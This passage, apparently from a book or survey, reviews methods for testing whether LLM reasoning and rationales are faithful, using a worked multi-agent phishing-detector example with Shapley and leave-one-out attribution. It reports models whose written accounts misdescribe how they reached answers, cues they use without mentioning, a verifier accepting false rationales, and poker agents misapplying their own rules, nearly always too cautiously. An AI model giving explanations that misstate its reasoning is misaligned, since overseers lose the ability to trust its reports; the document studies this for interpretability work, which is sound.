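Deleting a sentence from the reasoning doesn't delete what the model knows. If the reasoning says that copper conducts electricity and the investigator cuts that sentence, the model can still use the fact when it answers. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the knowledge from the model:

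1. The model writes its reasoning for a multiple-choice question, and the investigators split it into sentences.
2. They take one sentence and train the model further so that it becomes less likely to produce that sentence. The training targets words with content, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and changes only layers that are thought to store facts.
3. They ask the altered model for an answer without any reasoning.
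4. They repeat this from the original model for each sentence. If unlearning any one of them changes the answer, the reasoning as a whole counts as faithful.

They also scored individual sentences by how much probability the original answer lost:

effect of a step = p(original answer, original model) − p(original answer, model after unlearning the step)

Such training could simply damage the model, so Tutek and colleagues checked its answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, at least 94.8% of those answers stayed the same, and accuracy on MMLU barely changed.

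Across four fairly small models and four sets of questions, unlearning a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains of thought. Tutek and colleagues also ran the mistake test on the same models and questions. Unlearning changed more answers than the mistake test did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, for example 44% against 18% for LLaMA-3-8B on elementary science questions. This suggests that editing the text misses some reasoning whose content the model uses. But for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, mistakes changed 50% of the answers and unlearning only 22%.

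Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. If the answer stays the same after unlearning, the reasoning may have been unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach it. The figures could also be too high. One sentence in their worked example states the model's answer outright, and making a model less likely to write "the answer is B" might lower the probability of B regardless of the model's reasons.

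People also rated how well individual steps supported the answer. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the steps' measured effects, which is direct evidence that a step's plausibility only weakly predicts its importance to the model.

Unusually, the experiment includes only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, so the model did not need the written text to reach its answer. The unlearning test therefore shows whether the text expresses knowledge that the model also uses when it answers without reasoning, which is close to what one would want to know about a specialist that gives its label first. The test doesn't show that the text caused the answer.

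Most of a specialist's reasons concern the evidence it is given. Training the text specialist not to write "the deadline is very short" would not remove the deadline from the email, so the equivalent test for such a claim is to alter the email. Unlearning is better suited to background knowledge, such as the fact that fraudsters often announce new bank details, and it requires access to the model's weights.

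### Contradicting the explanation

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, propose a test that works for reasons written after the answer and needs no access to the weights. If an explanation is faithful, they argue, contradicting it should shift the model's prediction. An earlier version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), defines the score as

S = f(X) − f(X | ¬E)

where f(X) is the model's output for the question X, E is the explanation, and ¬E is a statement that means the opposite. Asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, a model answers no. The explanation is that similar poles push each other away. The investigator adds "similar poles pull each other closer" to the question, and the answer becomes yes, so the explanation gets a high score.

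The 2024 version also used the score to search for better explanations. GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 wrote an explanation of another model's answer, received the score and tried again. The loop stopped when the contrary statement reversed the answer or when it reached a set limit, which was 20 rounds in the reported results. On three datasets, the resulting explanations scored higher than those from two simpler methods and were more similar to human-written explanations.

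The magnet example casts doubt on Chuang and colleagues' claim that the score is a "sound and discriminative estimator of faithfulness". The added statement practically dictates the answer, so even a model that had memorized the answer to this question, without using any principle about poles, might change its answer. The test shows that the contrary text can change the model's answer, which doesn't establish that the model based its original answer on the original text.

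The same thing could happen with the text specialist. Suppose the deadline alone produced its label, but the specialist writes that the sender is not a known supplier. The investigator adds "the sender is a known supplier" to the email, and the label changes to legitimate. The specialist may not have considered whether the sender was known before reading that sentence. The sentence changes the label much as a planted cue that security has cleared the message would, and the false rationale receives the top score. Trying explanations until the opposite of one reverses the answer makes this worse, because it favours explanations whose opposites are persuasive.

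A useful control would be to also contradict relevant facts that the explanation doesn't cite, and count only the extra shift from contradicting the cited ones. The mistake test has a milder form of the same weakness, because a model may follow an inserted error instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used, as Tutek and colleagues point out.

### The objection that these tests only measure consistency

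Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that none of the tests that edit text measure faithfulness. The tests compare what a model writes under one input with what it writes under another. But the processes that produce an answer and an explanation could be entirely separate inside the model, perhaps without sharing parameters, and still produce texts that agree. Consistency would then be necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that nobody can judge whether a model's explanation is faithful without looking inside the model.

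A comparison of the existing tests covered 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Results varied widely by test. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of LLaMA 2-7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, scored 0% on the tests that use cutting, filler and mistakes but 100% on those that use paraphrasing and planted cues. It hardly reacted to any of the edits, which the first three tests count as failure and the other two count as success.

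These disagreements are a good reason not to report any single result as a model's faithfulness. They don't by themselves show that the tests fail, because the tests measure different things. Planting a cue can reveal that an explanation leaves something out, while cutting the reasoning short can show that the answer didn't depend on that reasoning. The same explanation can easily pass one test and fail the other.

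Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, avoids editing the input in specially chosen ways. It estimates how much each word or part of a word in the input contributes to the answer, and how much it contributes to the explanation, by masking random parts of the input and observing the effect. The measure is then

CC-SHAP = 1 − d(contributions to the answer, contributions to the explanation)

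where d is the cosine distance, which is small when the two sets of contributions have a similar pattern. The result lies between −1 and 1. If the bank details contribute most to the text specialist's label while the deadline contributes most to its rationale, the result will be low. Parcalabescu and Frank don't claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness either. A rationale could draw on the same words as the label and still misdescribe the part they played.

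Their objection holds against inferring a model's inner process from its text, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that an answer depends on the reasoning before it. The reasoning is an input to the answer, and changing it while holding the other inputs fixed is an ordinary way to test whether it has an effect. The model that followed the altered TV percentage did depend on its text, whatever happened inside it. But such an experiment can't show that the unaltered text describes the model's computation.

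Unlearning comes closer to meeting the objection because it changes the model's parameters. But the researchers still judge the result by the model's answers, without seeing the computation that produced them.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as a kind of self-consistency, in which a model's description of itself matches its behaviour over many inputs, and they propose training models for it. On this view, if a specialist's rationale gives the deadline as the deciding factor, the specialist should label similar emails differently when they have no deadline. That could satisfy a reader who mainly wants to predict the specialist's behaviour, but it might not satisfy one who wants to know how the specialist reached this particular label.

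### Whether the conclusion follows from the reasons

An investigator can also check, without editing anything, whether a model's conclusion follows from its stated reasons and whether the model then acts on that conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) applied both checks to LLM agents that play poker. Each agent wrote its reasoning, then a decision such as call or raise, and finally the action that the simulator carried out.

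Wang first compared the stated decision with the action, and the result depended almost entirely on how he extracted the decision. When a program searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match, the decision contradicted the action in 26.4% of the cases it could read for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang took the decision from a line that began with "DECISION:", the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The phrase search often picked the wrong option when an agent mentioned both, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger."

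Wang applies this criticism only to his own simple program, not to published faithfulness rates. Still, anyone who edits a specialist's reasoning and counts changed labels should have the specialist return the label in a fixed field, because some of the apparent changes may otherwise be errors in reading the label. The low rates are also less reassuring than they look, because the agent writes the action shortly after the decision and may just copy that decision.

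The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. In a separate run, Wang had the agents write their equity (the estimated chance of winning), the pot odds (the call as a share of the pot after calling), and a rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. It should have raised under the rule it had just restated, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

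Wang could classify 653 of the decisions in which Haiku departed from the reference action. In 33.4% of them, Haiku had misapplied its own rule despite reasonable inputs. Of these misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious. When Wang told the agents to apply the rule mechanically, the share of all decisions with a misapplied rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, misapplication accounted for only 8.4% of the errors he could classify.

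In these cases the numbers and the rule cannot fully explain the decision, since they imply a different one. A general tendency towards caution probably contributed. Even where the decision does follow from the numbers, the agent may have leaned towards it first and chosen its estimates to suit, because Wang didn't alter the reasoning to see whether the decision changed. The check also needs a stated rule. "The deadline is very short, so this is phishing" doesn't state one, so it is compatible with almost any label.

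### Is chain of thought an explanation by default?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They require faithful reasoning to be sound, to be causally relevant to the answer, and to disclose the relevant causes. To test relevance, they suggest negating a statement in the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the statement is irrelevant and should not be there.

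Besides unmentioned cues, their evidence includes errors that models correct silently. In their example, a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, and a few lines later uses "the hypotenuse length of 13" without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have got the 13 in a way it didn't write down. They also cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal processing when it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations, but gave a different account when asked how it had got the answer.

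Some of their conditions are too strict for judging a specialist. For example, the header specialist's rationale about the misread date was faithful, although its reasoning wasn't sound. The relevance test also has trouble with overlapping reasons, as edits to the email do. If the deadline and the changed bank details were each enough for a phishing label, both would count as irrelevant.

The main reply, from Zaman and Srivastava, is that incomplete reasoning need not be unfaithful. Results from Lanham and colleagues and from Tutek and colleagues also count against any claim that written reasoning generally has no effect on the answer. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning can be incomplete and still give useful insight into a model, and their first recommendation is only that people should not treat written reasoning as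 sufficient without further verification.

That recommendation survives the replies, which show that written reasoning often matters but not that it matters in a given case.

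## Measuring what each body of evidence contributes to the verdict

The experiments on single models start from a piece of text and test how it relates to an answer. When a case's evidence is divided into separate views, an investigator can start from the evidence instead. They can withhold the email's link, rerun the whole system and measure how much the verdict changes, without reading anything the agents wrote. The result shows which evidence the verdict depended on. It doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful, but investigators can check explanations against it.

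### One email and eight runs

A second invented email is sent in the name of the paper supplier. The text is a request for payment today into a new account, the link leads to an address with two letters of the supplier's name swapped, and the headers are only slightly odd. The manager gives a probability that the email is phishing, and the system flags any email scored above 0.5. The investigator tries every combination of views and averages several runs of each because the output varies.

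| Views that the system receives | Probability of phishing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Text | 0.60 |
| Link | 0.85 |
| Headers | 0.20 |
| Text and link | 0.90 |
| Text and headers | 0.65 |
| Link and headers | 0.88 |
| All three | 0.92 |

The simplest measure of a view's contribution is leave-one-out. Write v(S) for the probability when the system receives the set of views S, and N for the set of all the views. The contribution of view i is then

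LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

This gives 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04 for the text, 0.92 − 0.65 = 0.27 for the link and 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 for the headers. These add up to 0.33, although the three views together raised the probability by 0.82, from 0.10 to 0.92. Removing any one view also leaves the verdict unchanged, because the probability stays above 0.5. Single removals can therefore make it look as if the system would have flagged the email whatever it contained, even though removing all three views lowers the probability to 0.10.

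The text and the link are redundant because either alone keeps the probability of phishing above 0.5. The verdict changes only if the investigator removes both. Such redundancy is probably common in fraud detection, since a fraudulent email often has several things wrong with it, and developers use several specialists partly so that one can catch what another misses.

Small contributions are also hard to measure. Suppose the manager returns only yes or no, and v(S) is the share of runs in which it answers yes. The investigator needs about 1,600 runs of each version to distinguish 0.92 from 0.90 at two standard errors, but only about 20 of each to distinguish 0.92 from 0.65.

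### Sharing out the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to the email, it imagines that the views arrive one at a time in a random order, and credits each view with the change in probability when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average credit over all the possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

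The sum runs over every set S of views that doesn't contain i. |S| is the number of views in S, and n is the total number of views. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the views in S arrive before i.

Three views can arrive in six orders. The text comes first in two of them and raises the probability by 0.50 each time. It comes second in two others, adding 0.05 after the link and 0.45 after the headers. It comes last in the remaining two and adds 0.04 each time. The average is (2 × 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.45 + 2 × 0.04) / 6, or about 0.263. The same calculation gives about 0.503 for the link and 0.053 for the headers. The three values add up to the full 0.82, as Shapley values always do.

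The text contributes 0.04 by leave-one-out and 0.263 by Shapley value. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how much the verdict on this email would have changed without its text, which is hardly at all. The Shapley value also counts the effect the text could have had if the link had been missing. It therefore detects evidence that leave-one-out overlooks, but it does this by averaging over situations that didn't occur.

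The Shapley value also does not show how views work together. Suppose one system flags an email if either of two views is suspicious, and another flags it only if both are. When both views are suspicious, each has a Shapley value of one half in both systems. Its leave-one-out value is 0 in the system that needs only one suspicious view and 1 in the system that needs both. It therefore makes sense to report both measures, or just the table of eight probabilities, from which readers can calculate both.

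### Is the evidence necessary, and is it enough?

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, introduced a pair of scores that separate these questions. Its seven datasets contain texts in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. ERASER calls such passages rationales, but they are excerpts from the input, not reasons that a model has written. For an excerpt r from an input x, with p as the model's probability for the answer it originally gave, the two scores are

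comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence in its answer without the excerpt. Sufficiency runs the other way round from what its name suggests, since a low score means that the excerpt alone is nearly enough. Both scores also work for whole evidence views:

| Evidence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Shapley value |
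|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.263 |
| Link | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.503 |
| Headers | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.053 |
| Text and link together | 0.72 | 0.02 | |

For a single view, comprehensiveness is the same as leave-one-out. The advantage of ERASER's scores is that they also apply to groups of views. The bottom row shows that the text and the link together account for nearly everything, which their separate comprehensiveness scores don't reveal.

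ERASER describes these as measures of faithfulness, and they are reasonable ones when the explanation consists of highlighted passages. With a written rationale, the investigator must first decide which part of the evidence it refers to. If the header specialist writes that replies would not reach the supplier, the investigator would presumably remove the line with the reply address. The score then measures the effect of removing that line, so another specialist could cite the same line, draw a false conclusion from it, and score no lower.

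### Evidence that matters only in combination

Redundancy makes each view look less important than it is when the investigator removes views one at a time. Some evidence has the opposite problem and looks useless when the investigator adds views one at a time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, construct an example. They study systems in which several models, the proposers, each answer the same question and a summarizer combines their answers. In the example, every signal is 0 or 1, and the correct answer is

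Y = Z ⊕ X₁ ⊕ X₂

where Z is information that only the summarizer has, X₁ and X₂ are the reports of two proposers, and ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In other words, the summarizer's own signal is right if the two proposers agree and wrong if they disagree.

The proposers agree 90% of the time, so the summarizer is right 90% of the time if it ignores them. Reading one proposer's report doesn't improve this, because a single report doesn't show whether the two agree. With both reports, the summarizer is always right, so the proposers together add 10 percentage points even though each adds nothing alone. Each report also looks worthless in isolation, because it matches the correct answer only half the time.

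Leave-one-out does detect these proposers. Removing either one lowers accuracy by 10 points, so their contributions sum to 20 points even though the pair added only 10. In the email, the contributions summed to less than the total effect. Comparing the sum with the total is therefore a quick way to see whether redundancy (a smaller sum) or joint effects (a larger sum) dominate, although the two can cancel out if a system has both.

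(The proof in the paper contains a slip. It treats the summarizer's own signal as uninformative, and so gives an accuracy of 80% for a rival pair of proposers who are each right 80% of the time. With the signal, the rival pair reaches about 93%. That is still below 100%, so the argument survives.)

Joint effects can easily occur in emails. Suppose the text carries the supplier's signature and the headers show that the message came from a hotel's domain. Hotels send plenty of legitimate email, so neither fact is suspicious alone, but together they are. A specialist that sees only the text or only the headers can't detect the mismatch. A manager that can't see the email will detect the mismatch only if the text specialist's message mentions the supplier and the header specialist's mentions the hotel. Still, a joint effect doesn't show that the manager combined details from the rationales, because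 a manager that flags an email only when two specialists label it phishing would also produce one.

Zhang and colleagues also found in experiments that a proposer's own accuracy is a poor guide to its contribution. On competition mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate model by itself, at about 48%, but five of its answers led to an accuracy of only 35% when a model called Aya summarized them. With the same summarizer, five answers from AceReason-Nemotron led to 60%, though that model was right only about 38% of the time by itself. An approximate Shapley calculation had selected AceReason. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper gives accuracies of 35% in one table and 77% in another for what should be the same set of answers from a different model, QwQ-32B.

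### Removing agents from working systems

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, carried out the most systematic comparison of these methods on LLM agents. They treat attribution as a cooperative game with the agents as players. A contribution then depends on three choices: what the investigator measures, which combinations of agents they compare, and what they do to an agent when they intervene on it. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ only in the choice of combinations. Lu and colleagues define v(S) as the average score after an intervention on the agents in S, so their leave-one-out formula is

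φ(i) = v({i}) − v(∅)

Its sign is the reverse of the formula used for the email. An agent whose removal does harm gets a negative value.

They compare four interventions:

| Intervention | What the investigator does | What a large effect indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ablation | Removes the agent and runs the system again | The system depends on having the agent |
| Introspective removal | Asks an LLM judge what would have happened without the agent | The judge believes that the system depends on it |
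| Model replacement | Keeps the agent's role and instructions but runs it on another LLM | The choice of LLM matters in this role |
| Prompt optimization | Gives the agent instructions that an automatic optimizer has improved | The agent's instructions had room for improvement |

The teams had four or five agents running on GPT-5.4. Some also had an orchestrator that assigned subtasks and wrote the final answer. The teams worked on four benchmarks: crafting objects in a game modelled on Minecraft (PlanCraft), office tasks (WorkBench), research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

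Which agents seemed important depended heavily on the intervention. In the programming teams, only the Coder could edit the program. Removing it had a Shapley value below −0.6 in the two kinds of team without an orchestrator, by far the largest effect among the workers, but giving it better instructions raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03. Removing an orchestrator always did harm, with Shapley values between −0.16 and −0.34, but running it on the other of the two models changed little (−0.04 to +0.03).

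Leave-one-out usually found the same bottleneck agents as the Shapley value, and used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens than the methods that try many combinations. For agent ablation, the two methods' rankings had an average correlation of 0.82. Part of this agreement came from indispensable agents like the Coder, which any method will find. When Lu and colleagues always kept the indispensable agent in place, the correlation among the remaining agents was 0.11 lower on average. WorkBench had real redundancy, because two of its five agents did exactly the same job. Removing either one from the full team made hardly any difference, and in the teams without an orchestrator the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.50 or 0.10, depending on whether the agents could communicate.

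The email system is closer to WorkBench than to the programming teams, since no specialist is indispensable and their evidence overlaps. Leave-one-out also saves fewer runs when there are few views. It needs n + 1 versions of a run, while the exact Shapley value needs 2ⁿ, so three views take four versions instead of eight. An investigator who wants to explain one disputed verdict can usually run all eight.

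Asking an LLM to imagine an agent's absence took even less computation but was unreliable. On PlanCraft, the judges' predictions disagreed with the actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success and the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and scoring rubrics, self-correction and voting among several judgements did not consistently help. Randomness in the runs probably doesn't explain all of these errors. When Lu and colleagues repeated the actual removals, the rank correlation between repeats was 0.76 to 0.86. They tested four judges on four kinds of team, and in 15 of the 16 combinations the rank correlation between the judge's estimates and the actual results was below 0.76. This suggests that reading a complete log carefully is not a reliable way to tell which agent mattered, at least when the reader is an LLM.

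Contributions also depend on what the investigator measures. In a simulated medical consultation, replacing the model behind the specialist doctors slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but improved the score for ethical reasoning by 0.06. Similarly, a phishing detector must balance catching fraud against avoiding false alarms, and a body of evidence may help with one but not the other.

### An average contribution is not an explanation of a verdict

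Lu and colleagues average success over 100 tasks, which is appropriate for deciding which agent to improve, but the average gives little information about any one task. Suppose that removing the header view changes the verdict on 20 of 200 emails, 10 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, so the headers contribute nothing to accuracy, even though the verdicts on those 20 emails depended on them.

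The difference is especially clear in *SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) because its agents never look at an individual case. One agent describes a dataset of transactions, the next picks a learning algorithm and writes a program that trains a fraud classifier, and the last repeatedly revises the program. The finished classifier then labels the transactions. To measure what each agent contributes, Chen and colleagues disabled the agents one at a time on a set of about 590,000 online purchases. The full system had an F1, which balances missed fraud against false alarms, of 0.782.

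| Agent disabled | What took its place | F1 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that describes the data | Nothing; the other agents worked without the description | 0.674 | 13.7% |
| The one that picks the algorithm | A fixed starting program that used a random forest, a standard algorithm | 0.580 | 25.7% |
| The one that revises the program | Nothing; the first version of the program was final | 0.499 | 36.2% |

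This is good evidence that all three agents were useful on this dataset, but it doesn't explain why the system blocked a particular customer's purchase. The revising agent may account for a third of the F1 score and still have made no difference to that decision. Chen and colleagues call the optimization "fully interpretable" because the agent writes a diagnosis before each revision, but those diagnoses are about the program, and the customer would need an explanation of what the classifier did with her data.

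The drops are also not strictly comparable with each other. The drop for the agent that picks the algorithm depends on the random forest that replaced its choice, and a better default would have made the agent seem less important. One also can't add the three drops and treat them as shares of the system's performance, because they come from leave-one-out tests.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measure contributions separately for each question. They block the messages from one agent to another and run the system again with everything else unchanged. The contribution of those messages is the drop in the final answer's score, combined with any increase in how much the answer varies over five runs. The variation is useful when blocking the messages doesn't change the score.

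Their measure is meant to find channels that a developer can cut without harming performance, so it sets the contribution of a harmful channel to zero. This makes it unsuitable for explaining a wrong verdict, because the harmful channel is the one the investigator most wants to find. The measure also misses a channel that determines which of two wrong answers the system gives. If the system consistently gives one wrong answer with the channel and another without it, neither the score nor the variation changes. To explain a verdict, it is better to measure how much the manager's output changes, as with the phishing probabilities, whether or not the output is correct.

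### Deleting, blanking and swapping

The result may depend on what "without the link" means. The investigator can delete the link specialist's message, so that the manager receives only two messages. They can blank the link view, so that the specialist runs on an empty input. Or they can swap in the link from another email.

Suppose deletion lowers the probability of phishing from 0.92 to 0.65, as in the table of eight runs. Given a blank view, the link specialist might report that the email contains no links and label it legitimate, and the probability might fall to 0.45. If harmless links from other emails are swapped in, the probability might average 0.40. The system would flag the email after deletion but not after blanking or swapping. All three results would be correct, but deletion tests what happens when nobody reports on the link, blanking tests what happens when the email seems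 to have no link, and swapping tests what happens when the link is harmless. The accounts clerk who received the email probably cares most about the last case.

Each method also gives the system inputs it wouldn't normally get, and their unfamiliarity may cause some of the change in the output.

After a deletion, the manager's instructions may still mention three reports, and the manager may treat the missing one as suspicious. The remaining messages also move up in the prompt, which can itself affect the result. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with AceReason as the summarizer, putting the same five responses in ascending rather than descending order of the proposers' accuracy raised the summarizer's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points when it wasn't given the proposers' accuracy. Deleting an orchestrator can stop a system from running. Lu and colleagues note that a common solution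 is to record a score of zero, which mixes up an agent's contribution to the answer with its role in keeping the system running.

Deleting a specialist can also fail to remove its evidence. If the manager is given the whole email, it still has the link in its input after the link specialist is deleted. In a debate such as PhishDebate's, the other specialists may already have repeated the link specialist's findings, so the investigator has to rerun the whole debate without that specialist instead of deleting its lines from the finished transcript.

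Blanking a field keeps the format intact, but an LLM may take the empty field as a fact about the case. For example, it may conclude that an email has no links when the investigator has hidden them. A note that the links are unavailable would make this clear to the specialist, but the specialist might then guess, or give a cautious label where the system expects a real one.

Slany, Amling and colleagues, in *Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, use blanking in a system for financial audits. They replace one agent's information with an empty sequence, have the LLM write its answer again, and define the agent's importance as one minus the similarity in meaning between the new answer and the original. In their example, a user asks for the publications of a researcher called Ina Marie. Blanking the publication gives an importance of 0.40, while blanking the researcher gives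 only 0.05, even though the new answer no longer mentions her. Text similarity is therefore a weak test of whether the part of the answer that matters has changed. When the output is a verdict, one can compare the verdicts directly. Slany and colleagues also found that the importance scores were not additive, and they warn that correlations between the agents' information may distort the scores.

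Swapping gives every agent a realistic input, but the combination may be unrealistic. An email from a paper supplier with a link to a bookshop could look suspicious because of the mismatch, even though the bookshop's address is harmless. The result also depends on where the replacement comes from, so the investigator should average over many replacements and report how they were chosen. When Lu and colleagues swapped models, the ranking of agents also changed with the substitute. Agents that ran on one very small model did almost nothing useful, so switching an agent to that model amounted to removing the agent.

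If the methods agree, the investigator can be fairly confident that the view mattered. If they disagree, the report should give each method's result, because there is no neutral way to remove evidence.

### A view can matter when its rationale doesn't

Removing the link view removes the link specialist's label, confidence and rationale together. We therefore can't tell from the table of eight probabilities for the email whether the manager considers everything the specialists write or only their labels and confidences.

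Removing the link specialist from MultiPhishGuard made false alarms about four times as common, so the link evidence mattered a great deal to the verdict. The specialist's written rationale had no effect on the verdict, because MultiPhishGuard's formula does not use the rationales.

Whether the rationale is true doesn't affect these measures either. Suppose the link specialist labeled the email phishing because of the swapped letters in the address, but falsely wrote that the address was unusually long. If the manager used only the label, the link's Shapley value would still be 0.503. To find out whether that sentence influenced the verdict, an investigator has to change the sentence and keep the link the same.

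## What happens to the verdict when a specialist's rationale is altered

Two experiments come close to changing the sentence and keeping the link. In both, one agent sends a message to another, which can usually read the evidence itself before giving the final answer. Zhang and Wu changed only the reasons in the message. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, withheld or rewrote the whole message, including its conclusion. Most tasks were questions about short passages, not emails, but the receiver was in much the same position as a manager that gets both the email and a specialist's report.

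### Five versions of one rationale

In Zhang and Wu's pipeline, a reasoner reads passages and proposes an answer with a rationale. A verifier then reads the passages, the proposed answer and the rationale, and returns a final answer and a support judgment (yes or no) on whether the evidence supports the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was used for both the reasoner and the verifier. The 400 questions came from three datasets whose questions require facts from several passages: 200 from MuSiQue, 100 from HotpotQA and 100 from 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki below).

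The verifier handled each question five times, with the same passages and the same proposed answer:

| Version | Rationale that the verifier received |
|---|---|
| None | No rationale |
| Original | The reasoner's own rationale |
| Paraphrase | The same facts in different words |
| Entity swap | A key name, date, place or relation replaced by an incompatible one |
| Answer conflict | Altered so that it implies a different answer from the proposed one |

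One entity swap, for example, made Fiorello La Guardia mayor of Chicago instead of New York. Zhang and Wu compared each version with the original rationale and computed three quantities:

answer sensitivity = (questions whose final answer changed) / (all questions)

support sensitivity = (questions whose support judgment changed) / (all questions)

coupling = (questions on which both changed) / (questions whose support judgment changed)

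When the original version of all 400 questions was rerun to find the noise floor, the support judgment changed on 6 (1.5%), all from MuSiQue, and the final answer changed on 3 (0.75%).

In the results, the first figure in each cell is answer sensitivity and the second is support sensitivity:

| Version | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 14% | 1% / 3% | 3% / 4% |
| Paraphrase | 1% / 4% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 2% |
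| Entity swap | 6.5% / 41% | 2% / 34% | 15% / 55% |
| Answer conflict | 12% / 42.5% | 9% / 35% | 30% / 51% |

Paraphrases changed little more than a rerun did, so the verifier wasn't just reacting to unfamiliar wording. False statements changed the support judgment in 34% to 55% of cases and the final answer in 2% to 30%. Coupling for the false rationales was 3% to 35%, so the verifier usually kept its answer even when its support judgment changed. The verifier also wrote a short note with each judgment. When a false rationale changed the judgment, 65% to 79% of the notes mentioned the altered fact.

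Accurate rationales seem to have done little to improve the final answers, since accuracy with and without them differed by at most one point. Zhang and Wu also point out that removing the rationale hardly changed the overall share of supported answers. On MuSiQue, that share was 85.5% with the rationale and 86.5% without it, but only because changes to individual judgments mostly cancelled out. Of the 200 judgments, 28 (14%) changed, 15 in one direction and 13 in the other, compared with 3% when Zhang and Wu reran MuSiQue without altering anything.

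### What the support judgment measured

Zhang and Wu had instructed the verifier to check whether the rationale agreed with the evidence. A verifier that rejects a correct answer because the rationale puts La Guardia in Chicago may therefore be following that instruction. They repeated the experiment with a new prompt, asking the verifier only whether the evidence supported the answer. With the new prompt, false rationales changed the support judgment in 10% to 22% of cases, and paraphrases changed it in at most 2.5%.

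They also split the support judgment into three separate ones for the HotpotQA questions. These are the shares of cases in which the verifier said yes:

| Rationale | Evidence supports the answer | Rationale agrees with the evidence | Output as a whole is supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Entity swap | 90% | 12% | 12% |
| Answer conflict | 84% | 11% | 9% |

The verifier's judgment of the whole output followed its judgment of the rationale almost exactly, so the figures of 34% to 55% largely measure its judgment of the rationale. A phishing verdict is about the email, so the first column is a better guide to what a manager might do. In that column, false rationales lowered support by 10 and 16 points. The prompt without the instruction to check gave similar figures for the same questions, 10% and 21%. These effects are smaller but harder to dismiss, because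 neither the passages nor the answer had changed.

The final answer changed much more often when the task was itself a judgment. Zhang and Wu ran a smaller test on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims to be labeled as supported or refuted by the evidence. Entity swaps changed the label in 34% of cases and answer conflicts in 45%. A phishing verdict is more like these labels than like a name that the verifier can find in a passage. But the SciFact prompt included the instruction to check, which Zhang and Wu removed only in tests on the three question-answering collections. Some of the SciFact labels may therefore have changed because the verifier was marking down a false rationale rather than reassessing the claim.

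### Accepting a false rationale

In a human check of 48 corrupted rationales, 42 were valid corruptions. The verifier had still accepted the output in 16 of these cases, which Zhang and Wu call corruption overtrust. In 13 others, it had rejected a correct answer because of the false rationale. In the remaining 13, either the corruption had also affected whether the answer was correct or the rejection was reasonable. In a separate check, a person who couldn't see the verifier's judgments rejected or marked as unclear nine of ten false rationales that the verifier had accepted.

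Many of these cases may not be overtrust. In one, the altered rationale placed a company's headquarters in New York instead of Santa Monica, but the answer was still correct and the verifier could work it out from the passages. The verifier may have relied on the false statement, or it may have ignored the rationale and used the passages. Zhang and Wu describe a pattern of the second kind, in which direct evidence for the answer outweighs a false step in the rationale, but the verifier's output looks the same either way.

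The split judgments suggest that the verifier could often recognize false statements in outputs it had accepted. With the single support judgment, it accepted the output for 66 of the HotpotQA questions with an entity swap and 65 of those with an answer conflict. When it judged the rationale separately, it marked the rationale as disagreeing with the evidence for 54 of those 66 questions and 55 of those 65. In these cases, the verifier had either not looked for the false statements when making the single judgment or not counted them against the answer.

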